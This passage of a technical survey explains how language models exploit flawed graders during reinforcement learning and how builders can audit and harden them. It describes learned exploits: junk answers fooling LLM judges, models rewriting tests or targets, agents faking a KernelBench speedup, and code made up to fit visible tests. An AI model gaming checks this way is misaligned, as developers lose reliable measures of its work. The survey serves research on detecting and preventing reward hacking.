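All these results come from one small learner, one type of problem and runs of 300 steps. In the main runs, junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in real data. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not independent. In a longer run, the learner might also start using weaker exploits, and a larger learner might find tricks that nobody has listed.

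### Why the exploits needed hard problems

Exploitation developed only on the hard problems, which the base model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It did not develop on the easy problems, solved in five to seven of eight attempts, even at an exposure of 9.4. The way GRPO scores answers within a group explains much of this difference.

If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a prompt, their average score is *q* and their standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). An accepted answer scores 1, so its advantage is

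(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. The advantage is 1.87 for *q* = 0.2 and 0.70 for *q* = 0.64, so the same false reward counts about 2.7 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Rejections also matter, because on average a trick gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. A bare assertion that the judge accepts 30% of the time gains a little on hard problems and loses on easy ones.

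Lyu and colleagues turned this into a second score, *p*(*f* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* is the propensity and *f* the false-positive rate. It separated exploited from unexploited junk slightly better than exposure did, mostly because it gave less weight to the easy problems. In the example with 256 answers, the bare assertion scores 0.0100 at *q* = 0.2, slightly above the 0.0088 for the "{". If the judge accepted 26% of answers instead of 20%, the scores would be 0.0036 and 0.0073, and the "{" would come first. Calculating both scores is useful when a trick's false-positive rate is close to the judge's usual acceptance rate.

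Difficulty may not be the only cause, since the two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources.

### Fuzzing a program that grades

When the grader is an ordinary program, its builder can look for bugs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many unusual or malformed inputs and feeding them to the program. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed graders for mathematics, code, and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Ray generated answers with systematic defects, such as two contradictory results or code that prints the expected output instead of returning it, and gave each answer to a grader with typical bugs and to a stricter version of the same grader. An answer that only the buggy version accepts usually points to a missing check.

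Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and measured the false-positive rate after each.

| Grader | Buggy version accepts | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Marked final answer 23%; no contradictions 23%; tight tolerance 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Tool name 75%; argument values 37%; no extra fields 25%; no duplicates 12%; exact format 0% |
| Code | 55% | Printed output no longer counts 26%; hidden tests 0% |

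The most valuable check was requiring a marked final answer for mathematics and looking at the argument values for tool calls. Ray had planted the bugs, so the high starting rates do not show how common such bugs are. The zeros apply only to the generated answers.

Ray also tested some existing checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the correct number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 right answers. A validator for tool calls rejected all 80 bad requests, but it had failed to parse any of them, so a fuzzing report should count parsing failures separately from rejections.

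A simple search that saw only the rewards found an exploit within four attempts in every trial against the buggy mathematics and tool-call graders. However, it chose from a fixed pool of prepared answers, so the result shows how big the holes in the graders were, but not how often a real learner would produce such an answer. Fuzzing measures a grader's false-positive rate, and the builder still has to sample answers from the learner to estimate how often it would exploit the errors.

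### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a learner trains on tests that let wrong programs through. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while the extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it with the original tests in five runs and with the extra tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

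Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated each problem's leakiness. This is the share, among programs that passed the original tests, that failed the extra ones. Leakiness predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70.

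This audit grades the learner's own answers twice, so it needs no list of suspect answers. Its result reflects both the learner's propensity to give wrong answers and the grader's false-positive rate on them. The audit requires a better grader for the second pass and can miss rare errors. In training, 74 problems that had looked clean turned out to leak.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm. On problems outside the training set, the learner trained on the leaky tests did 0.20 points worse than the one trained on the stricter tests. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance. False rewards did not become more common during training, nor did their share grow when Zhang trained two of the models for 800 steps. In most cases the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.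 Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

This outcome is much milder than the takeovers by "{", probably because "{" can earn reward on any problem, so every false reward strengthens the same habit. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were genuine attempts with bugs, each useful on only one problem. On the problem that produced the most persistent false rewards, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. A builder with limited time should therefore probably first block tricks that work on many problems. Zhang's experiment covers only small models and short programs, and longer tasks may leave more room for exploitation.

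The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. An early version of the examination had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%. When two graders disagree, it is worth checking which one is right before changing either. This work can focus on a few problems, since 18 of the 250 accounted for about half of the false rewards.

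### Tricks learned before reinforcement learning

How readily a learner exploits a grader's errors depends on its earlier training, so the fine-tuning data need an audit as well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which the learner must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the learner can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A hidden check against the original puzzle shows whether the learner solved it.

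A successful edit always passes the test, yet only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B reached a cheating rate of 96%, and Qwen3-8B also came to cheat most of the time. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so the same contaminated data can affect models very differently.

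A separate experiment on three smaller models always used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models started cheating latest when the share was 5%. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every share, while another leveled off at 19% when the share was 5% and at about half when it was higher. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating demonstrations, and a learner rewarded only for passing the test also quickly learned to exploit it.

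CATCH, a test environment by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), contains coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. Lyu and colleagues cite it as showing that when exploitation starts depends on the model's initial propensity to exploit and on how hard it is to earn reward honestly. This agrees with their own results on mathematics.

The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. The cheating also spread to other programming problems, where the models could not edit the tests but could write code that returned the expected values for the visible ones. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated this way rose from 3% to 38%.

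Removing the cheats before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. A penalty for editing the files, which can be used when it is too late to remove the cheats, kept cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve at the real task. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter version reduced real solutions to zero.

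### What happens after a patch

A patch can remove an error completely and still leave the learner with something else to exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one kind of junk. In two runs, they blocked the kind with the highest false-positive rate. The learner had not exploited that kind first in the original runs, so it settled on the same exploit as before. In the other two, they blocked the kind the learner had originally settled on, and it exploited a different kind instead. These patches delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

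Exposure correctly predicted the winning kind of junk answer in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the predicted kind had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the junk had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

None of the four patches prevented exploitation, but the learner never exploited xVerify, a discriminative verifier that accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. To stop exploitation, a builder has to lower every exposure that the learner could reach within the planned training run, because if only the worst one is blocked, the learner will exploit the next.

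### Repeated attack and repair

A grader's builder can search for exploits before the learner does. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used three language-model agents to do this. One tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, a second changes the tests to block whatever worked, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. The loop repeats until the first agent fails or the budget runs out. Before any repairs, the researchers had found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks.

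The attacker in the loop could read the grader's code, which helped it find less obvious exploits. KernelBench, for example, rewards programs for running faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. One attacker slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model that could not see the code never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task.

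Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired graders with models stronger than the one in the loop. On KernelBench, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks that the stronger model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. These repairs also reduced the share of ordinary solution attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%.

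The KernelBench repairs initially had a worse problem in that the final grader rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. To save time, the researchers had replaced the third agent with a single reference solution. That solution did not use the standard method for loading custom code, so nobody noticed when the repairs blocked that method. After the researchers relaxed two of the grader's defenses, it accepted at least 92% of the honest solutions and still blocked all the attacks.

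*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. The researchers first moved the grader to a separate workspace that receives only the files it needs, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a relatively weak model. The table gives the success rates of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

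| State of the grader | Attacks without hints | Attacks with access to the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and attackers who could read the code still succeeded more than half the time. But repeated repair worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and fixing them all at once. With the same safeguards for honest solutions, that single repair left those attackers with a success rate of 83.3%.

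One task needed several repairs because each one exposed a weakness that had not mattered while an easier exploit was available. The attacker first replaced the tests, and the repair agent restored them. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on, and later overwrote the function's replacement. After further repairs, the attacker invented answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests and made the program exit early.

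A learner in training usually cannot read the grader's code, so the column for attacks without hints is closer to its situation. But the learner gets far more attempts than an attacker in these evaluations, and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Neither group trained a learner on the repaired graders, so the effect of the repairs on training is unknown.

Each repair also needs to be checked by running it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an LLM judged whether new unit tests would block known wrong patches. Running the tests showed that 30 of its 61 claims that a test would block a patch were false. It marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. A new test is useful only if the exploit fails it and the correct solution passes it, and running the test on each checks both.

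### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

A builder cannot patch an LLM judge line by line but can retrain it on answers it wrongly accepted. Zhao and colleagues did this with Master-RM, but tested it only on fixed answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a new learner against a retrained reward model.

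Researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies psychologists would prefer in a counseling conversation. The learner found habits that the reward model favored, such as starting with "Okay", which grew from almost none of the replies to about 60%. The researchers then collected about 15,000 pairs of replies, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed one of these habits, and added them to the 30,000 original training examples. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary comparisons. But when they trained a learner on it, quality on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. This learner exploited mostly different habits.

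Repairs can last longer in other settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new learners trained on repaired reward functions achieved near-optimal results in three simulated control tasks. In one task, managing blood glucose, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A patched grader therefore needs a test run at least as long as the planned training run.

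Developers can also keep looking for errors during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search for weaknesses in a fixed reward model while another learned to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In a simpler method from Baldo and colleagues, a language model reads 32 recent answers every five training steps and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favor. A second model then checks every new answer for the penalized habits.

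With the original reward model, this raised the average counseling score late in training from 3.39 to 3.84. It also improved the results with the retrained reward model. But the method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, and checking every answer adds computation to training.

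## Deciding how predictable the teacher should be

An audit rarely removes every quirk, so the builder also has to decide how predictable the teacher should be. A deterministic teacher is much easier to work with. The builder can replay an episode that earned a suspicious reward and get the same reward. A new version of the learner that gives the same answers as the old one gets the same score. To test a repair, the builder only has to submit the old exploit once, rather than the many times needed with a random grader.

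In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about scientific documents, using an LLM judge that graded 2,048 answers per step against rubrics of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. They ran the judge at a temperature of 0.1 to make the rewards less variable. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A low temperature makes sense with GRPO, because if two answers to a prompt are equally good, the algorithm treats any random difference between their scores as a difference in quality.

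Randomness can make a teacher harder to exploit. If the teacher is deterministic, a trick that has worked once on an input will work on it every time, and training will reinforce it every time. To avoid this, some designers repeat a game player's last move at random ("sticky actions"), run a simulated user at high temperature or drop rubric criteria at random.

A builder can have the teacher draw its tasks with a random number generator and record the seed, the number that starts the generator. The builder can then replay every episode, but the learner still can't predict the next one. Randomness only helps, though, if it lowers the average reward the learner gets from exploiting a quirk in the teacher, and many kinds of randomness don't.

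### Random errors average out

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on something else about the answer, such as a keyword. A learner can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, and the learner has a useless habit of starting with "Certainly". Wrong answers score 0.2 on average with or without the habit. The standard error of the measured average for wrong answers with the habit is 0.04 after 100 such answers and 0.004 after 10,000, so any apparent benefit of the habit disappears. If the grader instead accepts every answer that starts with "Certainly", and still accepts 20% of other wrong answers, wrong answers with the habit score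 0.8 more on average, and more training makes that difference clearer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random errors harm training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem. They swapped passes and failures for all 16 programs at once with a probability between 5% and 50%, making a new random choice each time a problem came up. They then scored the learner on 90 other problems using the correct test results.

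Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. With noise of up to 20%, it stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was two points lower. Because there were few runs, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. The best score of a run fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

The mathematics explains why the learner tolerated so much. Swapping passes and failures for a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

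(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*,

where *A* is the correct advantage. At *p* = 0.2 the learner still gets 60% of the correct signal, pointing the right way. At *p* = 0.5 nothing is left. Scores still rose from 0.49 to about 0.60 in those runs, probably because the noise did not affect a fixed penalty for leaving out the code block.

Errors on individual answers seem to lower scores more than errors that affect a whole group. The best score was 0.90 without noise. At 10% noise, it was about 0.89 when errors affected the whole group and 0.85 to 0.86 when they affected answers or test results separately. Separate errors scramble the ranking within a group, which GRPO learns from. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the results give some support to the low temperature that Bhattarai and colleagues chose, because a judge at high temperature errs separately on each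 answer.

For random errors in general, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a condition from the share of right answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.7, so on average a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one. If the difference is positive, the learner improves, and the errors mainly change how long that takes. If it is zero, the learner drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

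In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a delay can become a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi also report large differences between models. In one experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

### Repeatable errors can ruin training

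Plesner and colleagues note that their artificial noise does not represent persistent blind spots, which are the errors a learner can exploit. Egashira and colleagues tested those directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and added one kind of error at a time to the grading. Both models started with about 20% of answers right and trained for 500 steps.

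| Error added to the perfect grader | Qwen3-1.7B, right answers after training | OLMo3-7B, right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
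| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the model to behave differently. To earn the reward for "Certainly", the model started its answer with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all answers got the same score and learning stalled. To earn the reward for "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. The grader accepted these answers every time, while it accepted ordinary arithmetic only when the result was right. Training therefore made careful arithmetic less likely, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

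Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers are better than the rest. The researchers trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
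|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with bad answers, but it was rarer and died out before spreading. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were rare, but did less damage. The audit in the previous section, which multiplies propensity by false-positive rate, therefore predicts which trick will take hold but not how much harm it will do. The conditional advantage helps predict that harm, and a builder with a better grader can estimate this advantage from the same sampled answers.

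Learners can even do worse with a grader that makes fewer errors. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the learner can avoid them and still do the task. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but few builders would want answers written in these ways.

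The main results held across three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model. They come from one simple task with errors the researchers chose, so they explain how collapse happens but don't show how often it happens with real graders.

### Noise does not cancel a quirk

Adding random noise that averages zero to a grader's rewards does not protect it from exploitation of a known quirk, because the average reward for every answer stays the same, including any part due to the quirk. Flipping verdicts at random does not help either. If the grader's verdict *v* is 0 or 1 and the builder flips it with probability *p*, the average reward is *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*v*, so a verdict of 1 still earns more on average than a verdict of 0 whenever *p* is below 1/2.

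| Answer | Original reward | Average reward with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, but always accepted because of a quirk | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, and rejected | 0 | 0.2 |

The trick still earns exactly as much reward as a right answer. The noise has shrunk both rewards by the same factor, so it weakens the learner's training signal without protecting against the trick.

Making the quirk work less often, by contrast, lowers the trick's reward without lowering the reward for right answers. When Egashira and colleagues applied the "python" rule only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One model began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule and training was close to normal, probably because genuine attempts to answer eventually succeed more than half the time and then earn more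 reward than the trick.

The same reasoning fits another of their experiments, in which they replaced the flawed grader with the perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect grader on every second step prevented the "python" collapse, but using it on every tenth step only slowed it. For the milder errors, every tenth step was enough to make improvement arrive late instead of levelling off. In most cases the answers still contained the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

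Lowering a judge's temperature can make an exploit succeed more often. Suppose a judge that gives a one-word verdict accepts a lone "{" on some problem with probability 0.6. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier verdict, so it accepts the "{" every time. A trick with a probability of 0.4 would never succeed. Low temperature therefore turns the judge's tendencies into fixed rules, which makes some exploits more reliable and others less, so the builder has to audit the judge at the temperature used in training.

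Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this rounding for models that take a test. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct word as the score. Similarly, a judge with one-word verdicts could use its probability of approving an answer as the reward, which would give the "{" 0.6 every time. That removes the noise without raising the trick's reward to 1, though 0.6 is still far too high.

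A rubric can also reduce noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally variable, the variance of the total score is the variance for one criterion divided by (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With five equal criteria, the divisor is 5. With one criterion worth half the score and five worth a tenth each, it is only 3.3. They note that systematic errors, and errors that several criteria share, do not average out.

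Consistent verdicts from a judge don't guarantee that the learner will keep improving, as two comparison judges used by Plesner and colleagues illustrate. Both ran at temperature 0 and predicted whether each unit test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the learner reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but each judge had only one run, and the two curves came from different problems.

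### What randomness costs in precision

A random teacher makes it harder to tell whether one learner is better than another. Miller divides the variance of a test score into two parts. Variance between tasks arises because some tasks are harder than others, and variance within a task arises because repeated runs of the same task give different results. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

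√((between-task variance + within-task variance / *K*) / *n*).

Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.16 and a within-task variance of 0.08, which would fit a learner that passes about 60% of its tasks. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Four runs per task lower it only to 3.0, because extra runs reduce only the within-task part of the variance. A deterministic teacher would not remove all of that part, since the learner usually makes random choices too.

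Comparing two learners on the same tasks works much better, because a hard task lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out in the difference. If the gap between the learners' chances of success is the same on every task, only the within-task variance remains. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.08/200), or 2.8 points, with one run per task, and 1.4 points with four runs.

| Comparison of two learners on 200 tasks | One run per task | Four runs per task |
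|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each learner | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Same tasks, difficulties correlated at 0.5 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Same tasks, same difficulty profile | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Same tasks and profile, shared seeds, luck correlated at 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the third row, a real improvement of three points would be hard to detect with one run per task but barely detectable with four. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends such paired comparisons in general, because they add precision without new data.

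Scripted teachers often produce many tasks from one template, which can make results look more precise than they are. Two hundred tasks from ten templates may contain little more information than ten independent tasks. Miller uses a "clustered" standard error to account for the similarity between related questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

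The last row of the table shows the effect of shared random seeds. If the teacher makes the same random choices for both learners, such as the same requests in the same words, neither gets an easier draw. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied the idea to the random numbers that models use to choose their words. They prove that

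variance with separate seeds = variance with shared seeds + 2 × covariance of the two scores.

Sharing seeds helps when the same random numbers tend to make both learners succeed or fail together. On standard benchmarks, it led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The researchers expect the largest gains for similar models, such as two versions of one model, which builders usually compare during training. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces the method to "common random numbers", an older technique for comparing simulations.

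Even when the teacher uses the same seed for two learners, their conversations soon diverge, so it may make a different number of random choices for each, and later choices no longer use matching random numbers. Giving every decision its own seed, based on the task and turn number, avoids this. Head-to-head judging has a problem that is harder to fix. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when a judge compares the answers of three or more models in pairs, shared seeds can change the ranking, however many samples there are. Shared seeds are therefore safer for comparing average scores than for ranking models by pairwise comparisons.

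### What economists know about secret rules

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people exploit the rules by which they are paid or tested. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates who cannot predict an examination will study everything.

In one model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. The employer can only set pay using formulas that add up measured performance on the two tasks with fixed weights. If the worker knows the weights in advance, no choice of such formulas will make both types of worker put effort into both tasks.

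The opaque alternative is to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task counts more. A worker who dislikes risk then has a reason to do both tasks, as insurance against an unlucky toss. For example, suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort and only the task that wins the toss earns pay, at a rate of 1. The model gives these efforts:

| Worker's risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
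|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Below about 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0 |

Opacity adds risk, for which the employer has to compensate the worker. Ederer and colleagues prove that known weights are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Opacity is better when, for instance, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

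The starting point resembles training, since the builder often doesn't know which part of a task is easiest for the learner, and a learner tends to improve on whatever is easiest to get rewarded for. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the learner isn't risk-averse and belongs in the bottom row of the table. Tossing a coin between two sets of scoring weights gives it the same average reward as fixed weights halfway between them. This is only approximately true in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, but that division doesn't give the learner the worker's motive to insure against the coin toss.

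Ederer and colleagues restrict the employer in their model to simple formulas, partly because people struggle to understand complicated contracts. This excludes an option that is easy to program, which is to reward the learner only when both parts of a task succeed. That rule encourages balance even without risk aversion, but a weak learner may almost never succeed at both parts.

Even secret weights need to change. A worker has to choose before seeing the outcome, but a learner tries millions of answers and can discover any fixed weights from the rewards. Random requests, like those of the tutor that names objects, work for a different reason. They change which action is right, and the learner can see each request before it acts, so it earns less on average if it ignores them.

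In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether a teacher should announce what a test will cover. In his model, the test can cover only some of the topics, and the answer depends on how much effort learning takes. Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 topics and each tested topic is worth 10 points. If the teacher announces the topics, a student will learn those ten as long as each takes less than 10 points' worth of effort. If the teacher keeps them secret, each of the 100 topics is worth only 1 point on average. A student who can learn a topic with half a point's worth of effort will then learn all 100, but one who needs 3 points' worth will learn none. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard.

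This argument depends on average reward and doesn't require risk aversion, so it applies to a trained network better than the coin toss does. For a network, a fixed set of training tasks is like an announced test, and fresh draws from a large pool are like a secret one. When success is rare, the result resembles a student deciding that studying isn't worth the effort, because a network trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. A builder might therefore start with a small, predictable set of tasks and widen it once the learner succeeds regularly. The learner can memorize the small set, so a high score on it is not a reason to stop there.

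## Randomizing the teacher

The best-documented experiments with randomized teachers vary how a game responds to actions, how a simulated user replies, or which rubric criteria count. The Atari experiments are the oldest and have the clearest results, though their learners are long out of date.

### Sticky actions in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare learning algorithms. The Atari console had no source of random numbers, so each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

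*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that does this deliberately. It stores every history of actions and screens it has seen. Because nothing in the game is random, it has to try an action only once after a given history to know the result. It follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

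Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to defeat such algorithms. At each time step, the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the agent's new one. The average delay is only a third of a step, but a memorized sequence depends on exact timing. If the sequence changes action 20 times, all 20 changes happen on time in 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of games.

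They tested this on five games, training each algorithm for 50 million frames. DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from what is on the screen, was a standard learner at the time.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
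| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game and a tenth as much with sticky actions. The comparison was reasonably fair to the Brute, because the researchers had adapted it to estimate the probability of each outcome of an action. Sticky actions also lowered the scores of learners that didn't exploit determinism. DQN lost at most 11% in any game, and a learner that used hand-designed features of the screen lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

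Other kinds of noise can hurt an agent's performance more than sticky actions do. In Q\*bert, a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Replacing the agent's action with a random one would sometimes cause that move, however well the agent played. A sticky action only repeats an action the agent has just chosen, so the agent can prepare by choosing to do nothing before it reaches the edge.

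An agent trained with noise may also score lower on a deterministic test. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who found that agents trained with noise scored lower in the unmodified games than agents that memorized, but held up better when the games became noisy.

### Why random starts are not enough

Before sticky actions, many researchers randomized only the start of a game. Commonly, the agent did nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, so that enemies and hazards were in different positions when it began to play. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, note that this prevents an agent from relying on a single memorized sequence of actions but leaves the rest of the game deterministic.

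There are only 31 such starts, so an agent that can tell them apart needs to memorize at most 31 sequences. Sticky actions can delay the agent's moves throughout the game. If each of 20 changes of action can happen on time or late, there are more than a million versions to memorize. Machado and colleagues report that algorithms like the Brute still perform well with random starts, including starts taken from the middle of a person's game. In Freeway, waiting at the start makes no difference.

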